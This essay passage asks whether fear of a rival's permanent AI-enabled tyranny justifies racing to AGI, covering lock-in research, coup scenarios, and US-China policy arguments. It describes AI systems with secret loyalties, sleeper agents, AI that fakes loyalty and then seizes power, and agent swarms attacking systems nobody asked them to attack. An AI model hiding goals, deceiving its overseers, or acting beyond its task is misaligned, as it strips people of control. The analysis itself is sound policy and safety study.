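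Russell changed his mind at least partly because war had become so much worse. In 1945 he believed that a war might be short enough for civilisation to survive, but by 1961 both sides had hydrogen bombs. He could therefore reach a different conclusion while still thinking Soviet rule just as evil as before.

### The argument from reversibility

Russell's reply depends on *reversibility*, the possibility that people will one day escape or reform a tyrannical regime. He does not have to show that life under the regime is tolerable. A simple calculation shows how much difference reversibility makes.

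Suppose humanity would otherwise have a million good years ahead, and that life without freedom is worth nothing, as Jaspers held. A world tyranny that lasts 200 years then destroys 200 good years, while extinction destroys a million, so extinction is 5,000 times as bad. If the tyranny lasts as long as humanity does, the two disasters are equally bad. If life under it is worse than no life at all, a permanent tyranny is worse than extinction.

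Jaspers's equal weighting of tyranny and extinction is therefore hard to defend on utilitarian grounds if the tyranny eventually ends, even if he is right about how bad life under it would be. He might reject the calculation, since he did not think freedom could be traded for safety. But he cared about freedom, and many more people could be free after a temporary tyranny than after extinction.

Nuclear war might not cause extinction, so the calculation overstates the case against it. McMahan reports that most scientists thought extinction unlikely when he wrote, though he adds that later research on *nuclear winter*, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, had increased the estimated risk. If the chance that a nuclear war would end humanity were only 1%, the expected loss from extinction alone would still be 10,000 good years, fifty times the loss from the 200-year tyranny.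 Survivors might rebuild after a war, and subjects might overthrow a tyrant, so the comparison depends mainly on how likely each disaster is to be permanent.

The case against deterrence also grows stronger over longer periods. Russell observed that an accidental nuclear war was not very probable in any given month but would become almost certain if the cold war went on long enough. If the risk was 1% a year, it would come to about 26% over McMahan's thirty years and 63% over a century. The chance that a tyranny will fall accumulates in the same way. Someone who takes a long view therefore has reason to risk domination rather than keep up deterrence indefinitely, since deterrence will probably fail at some point and a tyranny will probably end.

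If the regime could never fall, one of those reasons would disappear. A person who greatly feared permanent tyranny might then accept some risk of war and keep the deterrent while looking for a safer arrangement. By the rule from the worked example, the choice depends on how L compares with K. L is tiny compared with the loss from extinction if the tyranny lasts a few centuries, but it could be larger than K if the tyranny is permanent and cruel. In that case, even a modest reduction in the risk of domination might justify keeping the weapons.

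Russell argued from the historical record, and events after 1961 supported him. The Soviet Union relaxed some of its controls in the 1980s and broke up in 1991, without a nuclear war. But it had rich and powerful rivals throughout its existence, as have most tyrannies in history. No government has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no direct evidence of how long one would last. Past tyrants also grew old and depended on soldiers and officials who might stop obeying them. A world tyranny with those weaknesses would probably end too, though perhaps more slowly. But Russell's argument would not apply to a regime that AI had freed from them.

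## Whether AI could make a regime permanent, and whose regime

The most extreme tyrannies of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years, Soviet repression eased greatly after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao died. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or whether these ones ended by luck. If they are short-lived by nature, Russell was right to expect people to outlast them, but if these ones ended by luck, a later tyrant could learn from their mistakes and rule for much longer.

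### What has ended tyrannies so far

Caplan thinks succession did the most to loosen totalitarian rule. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he traces most of the ideological change in the Soviet Union and China to the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao. Those leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this from its future leaders by isolating the country, but then it risks falling behind its rivals.

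Outside rivals can therefore weaken a tyranny without attacking it. Some also attack, and foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia. Economic failure, too, probably threatens a regime most when a richer neighbour can outspend it on weapons or shows its people that they could live better.

A leader's death seems to matter less in ordinary dictatorships than in the totalitarian regimes Caplan studied. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Some regimes have also partly solved the problem of succession. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), a study of 258 post-war autocrats who were not monarchs, found that elites accepted a ruler's son as heir where no party had experience of choosing a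 leader.

A tyrant's remaining weakness is the need for obedient soldiers, officials and workers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, provided the rest of the army did not intervene.

### How AI could remove these weaknesses

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly argues that a regime with AGI and unchallenged military and economic power could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to do this.

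A regime could protect itself from defection by having AI systems that share its goals run the army, the police and the factories. No general could then change sides, and no strike could stop production. The regime could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect even constant surveillance of every person to take only a small part of a rich future economy.

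They doubt that a regime would need to go that far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It could probably let its subjects think and say what they liked, because its survival would no longer depend on their support.

To solve succession, a regime has to preserve its goals after its founders die. Writing does this badly because the dead can't explain how their words apply to new situations. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored AI that had learned the founders' aims in detail could answer such questions, and so could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one.

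Computers can also copy data almost perfectly. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of a file, and each has an independent 1% chance of an error in a particular digit. If the regime uses the digit that most copies agree on, it will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, or about once in 100,000 with five copies. More efficient methods exist, and they work for calculations as well as storage. These methods don't protect against an earthquake that destroys a whole data centre, so the regime would keep copies all over the world.

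A perfect copy of a goal is not enough, however. An AI that governs has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- For an important decision, the regime restarts the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know.
- It briefs several copies separately, giving them the arguments in different orders, and checks whether they agree.
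- It returns working systems to a tested state as often as it can, and has other AIs supervise those that need long experience.
- If certain ideas keep changing the systems' goals, it bans those ideas. In the extreme case it ends all philosophical and technological progress.

A regime that rules the whole world would have no outside rival to invade it or show its people a better life, so it could stagnate without being overtaken. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could stop changing.

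In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that a ruler might not need to repress anyone. If most future minds are artificial, their makers can choose what those minds want, and a dictator could fill the world with subjects who sincerely support the dictatorship. He also argues that a regime can start without all these tools, as long as it is secure enough to survive until it can make itself more secure. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

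As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a world government has a 5% chance of falling in its first ten years. If the risk stays at 5% a decade, it has an even chance of falling within about 135 years and will almost certainly fall in the end. But suppose the government lowers the total risk to 2.5% for the next 20 years, 1.25% for the 40 years after that, and so on, halving the risk each time the period doubles. The chance that it *ever* falls is then just under 10%.

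### Which steps are solid?

The mathematics of error correction is well established, and people already copy data to many places. Finnveden and colleagues call this part of their argument solid. They say the same of the claim that a regime with complete dominance and loyal AI could prevent a rebellion, although they worry that such centralisation might let a single cyberattack do worldwide damage.

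Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goals and keep them from changing. The first task, known as the *alignment problem*, remains unsolved, but a regime would face a relatively easy version of it. It would need only human-level AI, the systems could be slow and expensive because it would allow no competitors, and their goals would only have to be close to what the rulers wanted. Even so, an AI could behave well in every test and still be disposed to rebel on seeing something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading an AI's internal workings would reveal this. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

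*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that a regime is already dominant, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to set up such a regime. It therefore addresses what a winner could do, and gives no reason to think that any state could win.

The difficulty of alignment also affects how likely each disaster in the worked example is. If alignment turns out to be too hard, a victorious rival could not make its rule permanent, because its misaligned AI systems would probably take power from it, as Finnveden and colleagues expect. Evidence that alignment is difficult should therefore make a cautious state worry less about rival lock-in and more about the shared catastrophe, and both changes count against racing. Evidence that alignment is easy has the opposite effect.

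### How likely is a permanent tyranny?

The best-known estimate is Caplan's 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5% a century. When he quoted the estimate on Econlib (2008), he acknowledged "the complexity and guesswork inherent in answering this question". He based it on his considered judgement about succession, surveillance and world government rather than calculating it from data, and he made it long before the AI systems of the 2020s.

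In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower, at below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. It argues that a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and that no regime has come close to doing all three. New technology could also help people organise resistance. In an earlier version of the profile, the organisation disagreed with Caplan, arguing that most long-lasting tyrannies would not be truly perpetual. That is probably right, but his estimate only required a regime to last a thousand years, so the two sides were partly answering different questions.

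MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is not an estimate of the chance of tyranny, because it includes good outcomes becoming permanent as well as bad ones. His case is stronger on what technology will allow than on what people will do with it. For the latter, he relies mainly on the many historical rulers who tried to entrench themselves, but nearly all of them eventually failed, and none had AGI.

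None of these figures can be used directly in the rule from the worked example. A state deciding whether to race needs to know how likely the rival's rule is to be permanent if the rival wins. The published estimates give the overall chance of permanent rule, which also depends on whether anyone wins. For example, if there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian state comes to dominate the world and a 15% chance that it then entrenches itself, the overall risk is 0.75%, but the relevant figure for a state that fears losing is 15%.

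### If the rival's rule is only long

Ord distinguishes a permanent dystopia from a "dark age". A dystopia is an existential catastrophe, in his sense, if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, whereas humanity still has all of its potential after a dark age ends. By this standard, a thousand-year tyranny could be a dark age, however terrible for those who lived through it.

In the worked example, a state that cares little about the prize should bid for dominance only if rival lock-in is more than twice as bad as a shared catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would be permanent but the rival's rule might not be. On a long view, a temporary tyranny counts for almost nothing beside the loss of the whole future. If the rival's rule has a 50% chance of being permanent, a permanent tyranny then has to be more than four times as bad as the catastrophe to justify the bid. At 20% the factor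 is ten, and at 5% it is forty.

The same discount applies to catastrophes from which humanity might recover, which include many possible nuclear wars. If a catastrophe has only a 50% chance of being permanent, the discount halves all these factors. Uncontrolled AI is harder to recover from, so the discount gives less support to racing when the main danger is loss of control.

People who care mostly about those now alive, and their children and grandchildren, have no reason to distinguish a regime that lasts a thousand years from one that lasts forever. Most governments probably reason this way, which may be why they can fear a rival's victory as though it would be permanent, even when nobody has shown that it could be.

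The technology that could make a regime permanent could also enforce a compromise. Finnveden and colleagues point out that states which don't trust each other could jointly build AI systems for this purpose. MacAskill describes a treaty under which two countries build all their military and police AI to obey its terms and can inspect each other's systems to check. This would solve Fearon's problem of enforcing a bargain, but it requires far better methods of determining an AI's goals than exist now. Another drawback is that each regime might become permanent within its own borders.

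### Tyranny inside the winning state

This mechanism works the same way whoever uses it. Caplan warned that fear of global catastrophes might lead countries to unite under a world government, and that unification could be the greater threat. A successful bid for dominance would also unite the world under one authority. If a small group then captured that authority, it would gain the dominance the bid had won.

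Forethought's April 2025 study of coups explains how this could happen even in an established democracy. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, well beyond what systems could do at the time. Such AI would make coups easier in three ways.

*Loyalty to a leader.* Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, which is one of the main protections against a coup. AI systems that replace them might not refuse. In one of the study's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The head of state can later give them an illegal order.

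In a secret loyalty scenario, the chief executive of an AI company replaces most of the staff with obedient AI and tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually one designs systems for the army. Researchers have already built small-scale examples of "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

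A few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to the most capable AI, perhaps on security grounds, and use it to plan a takeover that nobody else has the means to detect or resist.

In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson groups possible coups by where the force comes from. Plotters might take control of the existing army through its chain of command, secret loyalties or hacking. A private group might build its own army, since automated factories could produce one quickly and with no workers to raise the alarm. An elected leader might need hardly any force, and could use AI to win elections, watch opponents and find legal ways around each check on their power.

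The study does not estimate how likely these scenarios are. It argues that the risk is serious, that it is much higher if a single project leads the field, and that people who seized power in the leading country could go on to control the world and stay in power indefinitely. A coup could also fail if the plotters' AI only pretended to be loyal. The AI might help them gain power and then take it for itself, which would end in the shared catastrophe.

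Forethought recommends three kinds of safeguard:

- **Rules for AI.** AI systems should obey the law, refuse to help with coups and refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to seize power.
- **Enforcement.** Developers should have several independent groups test whether their models keep to these rules, audit models for hidden loyalties, and have security strong enough to stop even their own senior executives from tampering.
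- **Divided power.** Armies should buy AI from several developers. Companies should share their best systems with legislators, auditors and the public where that is safe, and governments should avoid merging AI development into one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

A leader set on seizing power could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought answers that many coups are opportunistic, so preventing the opportunity helps. It adds that even powerful people have a reason to agree to limits now, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to take over. That reason will weaken as it becomes clearer who is ahead.

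### Adding the risk at home to the comparison

The worked example gave the bid a 70% chance of dominance and counted all of it as success. Now let h be the chance that dominance ends in a permanent tyranny at home, and suppose that this would be as bad as rival lock-in. The bid's total chance of permanent tyranny is then 10% + 70% × h, compared with 20% for the settlement. If the prize is negligible, the bid is better only if:

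(0.1 − 0.7h) × L > 0.2 × K

| Chance that the winner becomes a tyranny | How many times worse than the catastrophe permanent tyranny must be |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 5% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 6.7 |
| 12% | 12.5 |
| 14.3% or more | the bid is never better |

Very cautious states are the most sensitive to this risk. With the original scores, a state on the linear view would still make the bid unless h was above 43%. At a curvature of 100, where fear of rival lock-in had made the bid the better choice, the settlement becomes better again once h passes about 10%.

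The calculation so far is unfair to the settlement's critics because it ignores the risk of a coup under a settlement. If such a coup were equally likely and equally bad, the two risks would roughly cancel. But it would arguably be less bad, because a clique that seized one of two rival powers would rule only part of the world and still face an outside competitor. Suppose it is half as bad. The condition becomes (0.1 − 0.3h) × L > 0.2 × K, and at h = 10% the factor is 2.9 instead of 6.7. The gap would narrow further if defence became so much easier than attack that even half the world could remain a tyranny for ever, which MacAskill considers possible.

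The race may also make a coup more likely. Military competition encourages armies to automate before anyone has checked whom the machines will obey, and a government that wants to move faster or better protect its secrets may merge its AI companies into one project. Suppose this cuts the chance of rival lock-in from 10% to 7% and raises the chance of dominance from 70% to 73%, but also raises h from 2% to 8%. The total chance of permanent tyranny then rises from 11.4% to about 12.8%, even though the state is more likely to beat its rival.

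## The argument that democracies must win the AI race

Most American writers on AI see China as the main rival. Since 2024, several people influential in American policy have argued that the United States must build the most powerful AI first, partly because a Chinese government with superintelligence might rule forever. They also appeal to military strength, exports and national leadership. Of these reasons, only the fear of a rival's permanent rule should persuade someone who cares little about winning for its own sake, but they rarely separate it from the others.

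### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

The fullest version of the argument is Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He starts with military power, citing the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thinks the leader could even disable a rival's nuclear weapons, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers.

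Aschenbrenner then argues that China could compete. It could already make fairly advanced chips when he wrote, and in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Security at American AI companies was so poor that Chinese spies could probably steal the key algorithms or the finished models. A dictator who won the race could use robotic police and soldiers to remove the threats that ended past tyrannies, much as Finnveden and colleagues describe. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) intends, but he infers the danger from its record, including the detention of about a million Uyghurs.

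Like Russell in 1945, Aschenbrenner thinks one policy would make both disasters less likely. He argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a critical point to make its systems safe, but with a two-month lead it could not stop that long and would rush ahead for fear of China. If he is right, a long lead makes both rival lock-in and loss of control less likely than a close race does, so nobody needs to decide which is worse.

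Aschenbrenner says much less against a settlement than against a close race, though both are alternatives to a long lead. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, since whoever rebuilt them first could threaten everyone else. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement that left both countries with strong systems would be safer than a complete ban, but only if a country that cheated would need years to pull ahead.

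Aschenbrenner's own plan ends in a settlement. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. The CCP would go on ruling China. One weakness of this plan, shared with the Baruch Plan, is that the weaker side would have to trust the stronger one to keep its word after the transition. China would also have reasons to act, including by sabotage, before its defeat was certain.

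### Tyranny, markets and leadership

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his aim of "robust military superiority" for the coalition, which would also share the benefits of AI with more and more countries that supported its "strategy to promote democracy". Military superiority could stop an autocracy from conquering the democracies, so it belongs to the downside case. Spreading democracy is a separate aim that is part of the prize, and a government could give it up and still defend itself.

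The official documents are more openly about winning. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Neither passage mentions permanent tyranny, at least as quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. The plan also promotes exports of American AI technology. These exports might limit Chinese influence, but promoting them would make sense as trade policy even if no regime could become permanent.

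The commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project sets a demanding standard. The refugees who pressed for the bomb feared a German programme that did exist, at least at first. By that standard, fear of China justifies a similar effort only if China has a comparable programme or would soon start one.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes a more detailed argument. The company fears that AI will end the CCP's dependence on human enforcers, and cites the automated surveillance of Xinjiang as an early example. It wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It also hopes that American AI will underpin the world economy and give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade.

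Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, not a finish line after which one side has won for good. That makes its paper a weaker argument for racing than Aschenbrenner's essay, because democracies that fell behind might catch up, and defeat would be much less terrible. Anthropic can still argue that Chinese AI would strengthen repression in China and in countries that buy Chinese technology. But an American lead might not prevent that, since a regime could probably watch its own people with systems a year or two behind the best.

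Anthropic also has money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, made a similar charge in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which cited an expert who described Amodei's rhetoric about China as "hostile" and "groundless". Restrictions on Chinese developers would help Anthropic, which is a good reason to check the company's premises against other evidence but does not show that any of them is false.

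### Spending the lead

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that AI companies needed to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

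He proposed three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where laws hindered such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

However, Amodei wrote that the slowdown was "limited by the lead" that American companies had over authoritarian regimes, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slowed down more than that, projects associated with the CCP would pull ahead. He expected those projects to run the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and to be able to "militarily dominate democracies" if they survived those risks. He therefore thought that a Chinese lead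 would make both disasters more likely.

Shultz objects that Amodei gave no evidence that Chinese developers ignore alignment, and that American companies have hardly prevented misalignment themselves. The swarm that alarmed Amodei was American. There is some evidence about Chinese developers. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures measure publication and misuse, so they are weak evidence about who is more likely to lose control of an AI.

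The ceiling also creates a problem for Amodei's plan. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but in May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". On those figures, the current lead is too short for the delay he wants. The United States would have to widen it or persuade China to slow down too, and he proposes both. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad.

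A joint slowdown could give the United States much more time for safety work than its lead alone would. Suppose that at full speed the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 12 months and China in 18. If only the United States slows down, it can gain at most six months before China overtakes it. If both halve their pace, the United States arrives after 24 months and China after 36, so the United States gains a year and is still a year ahead. That gain depends on China keeping the agreement, which is why Amodei stresses verification.

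In November Amodei outlined possible American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. But *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China. His main objection to a pause therefore seems to be that the rival might not stop.

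Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Others thought any slowdown too risky. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had been posting about the importance of winning. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that it was seeking rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Even if Sacks is right about who would profit from regulation, that does not settle how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead, or whether a Chinese lead would be permanent.

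### Four assumptions and a concession

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is the most systematic reply to the case for racing. It identifies four assumptions behind that case, listed in the first four rows of the table. The fifth row is another assumption that Aschenbrenner and Amodei need for their claim that a lead makes AI safer.

| Assumption | Who needs it | Support |
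|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible soon | Anyone who wants to race now | Much stronger than in 2024, since AI now helps to build its successors |
| Controlling it first brings a decisive strategic advantage | Aschenbrenner; Amodei needs at least military dominance; Anthropic needs less | Disputed, with no direct evidence |
| A rival with that advantage would be a disaster | All three | Technically plausible, but the rival's aims are uncertain |
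| The rival is racing or will race | All three | Mixed |
| The leader will spend its lead on safety | Aschenbrenner and Amodei | Some voluntary commitments |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four of their assumptions for the sake of argument. They still think racing is a mistake, because it makes several catastrophes more likely. They count as catastrophic any event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they list five:

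- An AI with goals of its own takes power from humanity.
- A person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid change disrupts one social system after another until societies collapse.
- Competition leads people to hand over decisions to AI little by little, until they no longer control it.

Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first of these risks. Addressing the others also requires laws, agreements between states and new institutions, which take time to create. Racing also leaves less time for technical work. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. And a test that reveals a dangerous capability is of little use if competition prevents the company from stopping.

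Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to control it. Amodei gives this as his reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so by 2026 the same argument had become a reason to slow down.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the choice with scores for one of two competing states. They adjust the scores as they add their objections, and they say the order of the scores matters more than their size.

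| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Its rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the catastrophic risks added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about decisive advantage added | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last row. That is true only if a dominant strategy must score higher whatever the rival does. Racing alone now scores the same as mutual restraint, but racing is still better if the rival races, by 1 to 0. A state that could not influence its rival would lose nothing by racing and might gain.

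Their case therefore depends on their claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does. The United States should then hold back if the chance that China would do the same is above one-third on the last row's scores, or above two-thirds on the first row's. Counting the catastrophic risks makes restraint much easier to justify, but it still requires some hope that China would hold back too.

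Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic. They mention but set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's domination. If it is, the score for a race between both states could fall below 0, and a cautious state should hold back even when its rival is certain to race. If the rival's rule would be worse than extinction, their concession becomes much more important.

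### Would the winner be in control?

The second assumption, that being first brings a decisive strategic advantage, is doubtful, partly because a small lead may not be enough. If AI improves in many steps, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. States also have to manufacture weapons, and *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that having a model with a high benchmark score doesn't give a state drones or the factories to make them. The United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories.

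A lead may also be hard to keep, because a rival could steal a model instead of building one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level is needed to keep out the most capable states. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the risk of theft and wants companies to tighten their security quickly.

These doubts apply to a Chinese victory as much as to an American one. If nobody can gain a decisive advantage, losing the race is far less frightening, because other countries could resist the winner and catch up. The less likely a rival's victory is to bring lasting control, the worse its rule must be to justify a bid for dominance, because the race itself is just as dangerous either way.

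In 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark objected to Amodei's coalition plan, calling the competition a "suicide race". He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, and that an AI that escaped control would defeat democracies and autocracies alike. He pointed out that regulators demand numerical limits on the risk of accidents before they approve aircraft or nuclear reactors, and that no company could offer such limits for AGI. He thought that even people who feared permanent tyranny far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for control.

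Tegmark's argument works best as a reason for both the United States and China to stop. If China were certain to build an uncontrollable AGI anyway, American restraint would not remove the danger. But beating China would achieve little either, since China's rulers would probably lose control of their AI before they could use it to lock in their power.

Tegmark thought the United States and China could both hold back from AGI and build only "tool AI", defined as AI that people can reliably control. They would compete with these tools while nuclear weapons deterred each from trying to conquer the other. Critics replied that a sufficiently capable tool could help someone build AI that people can't control. Tegmark answered that safety standards would forbid the unrestricted assistants that made this possible. Those standards would have to hold in both countries, so his alternative needs a reliable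 settlement between them.

Amodei accepts that losing control of AI is a serious danger, but he believes that careful developers can avoid it and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that AI will obey Beijing. This criticism is not quite fair, since Amodei considers both possibilities.

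### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Even Aschenbrenner did not claim that China was racing in 2024. He wrote about what would happen once the CCP "wakes up to AGI", and expected visible leaps in AI to prompt this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the evidence on its investments supported the view that it was racing to build AGI. They add that governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many leading models, all of which would be unlikely if states were trying to win a race for world domination.

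Anthropic presents the evidence on the other side. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Chinese military strategists hope AI will help their forces overtake America's, and the military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese companies train models on restricted American chips in data centres abroad, and smugglers bring others into China. US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of *distillation attacks*, in which they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models to imitate it.

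All this shows a strong wish to keep up, but it is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. Beijing's AI+ Initiative gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy and in machines such as robots. A government can want that without trying to be the first to build an AI powerful enough to rule the world. Much of the evidence on either side is indirect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it describes.

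China may also lack the means to win. One analysis cited by Anthropic estimated that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic concludes that Washington should tighten its export controls and secure the lead while it can. But if the estimate is right, China is unlikely to overtake the United States soon as long as the controls hold, which makes a modest American slowdown safer.

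On balance, the public evidence suggests that China is an ambitious competitor trying to stay close to the frontier. It does not show a state programme like the one the American commission recommended. However, the older evidence may be out of date, because AI progress accelerated in 2026 and could have had the effect on Beijing that Aschenbrenner predicted. American calls to win the race may also help to start it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a DeepSeek researcher who felt he had "no choice" but to join a "cruel arms race" with other companies, and who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

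How China would respond if the United States slowed down matters more to the decision in Washington than what China is doing now. Nobody has good evidence on how China would respond, because the United States has not tried slowing down.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in an AI dialogue in September 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, did not expect a treaty but urged both sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the pace of development. During a Chinese state visit that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two countries manage an accident but would not limit what either builds.

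Amodei wants both talks with China and a lasting American lead, and Anthropic argues that the talks will go better if the United States has such a lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. He recommends that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal. If he is right, the United States can use its lead to bargain, but it will have to give up hope of keeping that lead permanently.

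## What happens when both sides fear the other's victory

Chinese leaders can make the same argument about Washington that American writers make about Beijing. If superintelligence could make a victor's rule permanent, they have good reason to fear an American victory, and they can read American essays that call for lasting military superiority. The worked example fixed the rival's odds at 10% for winning the race and 20% for cheating its way to victory under a settlement. But those odds can change, because a rival that also fears losing will respond to what the first state does.

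### Enmity and safety

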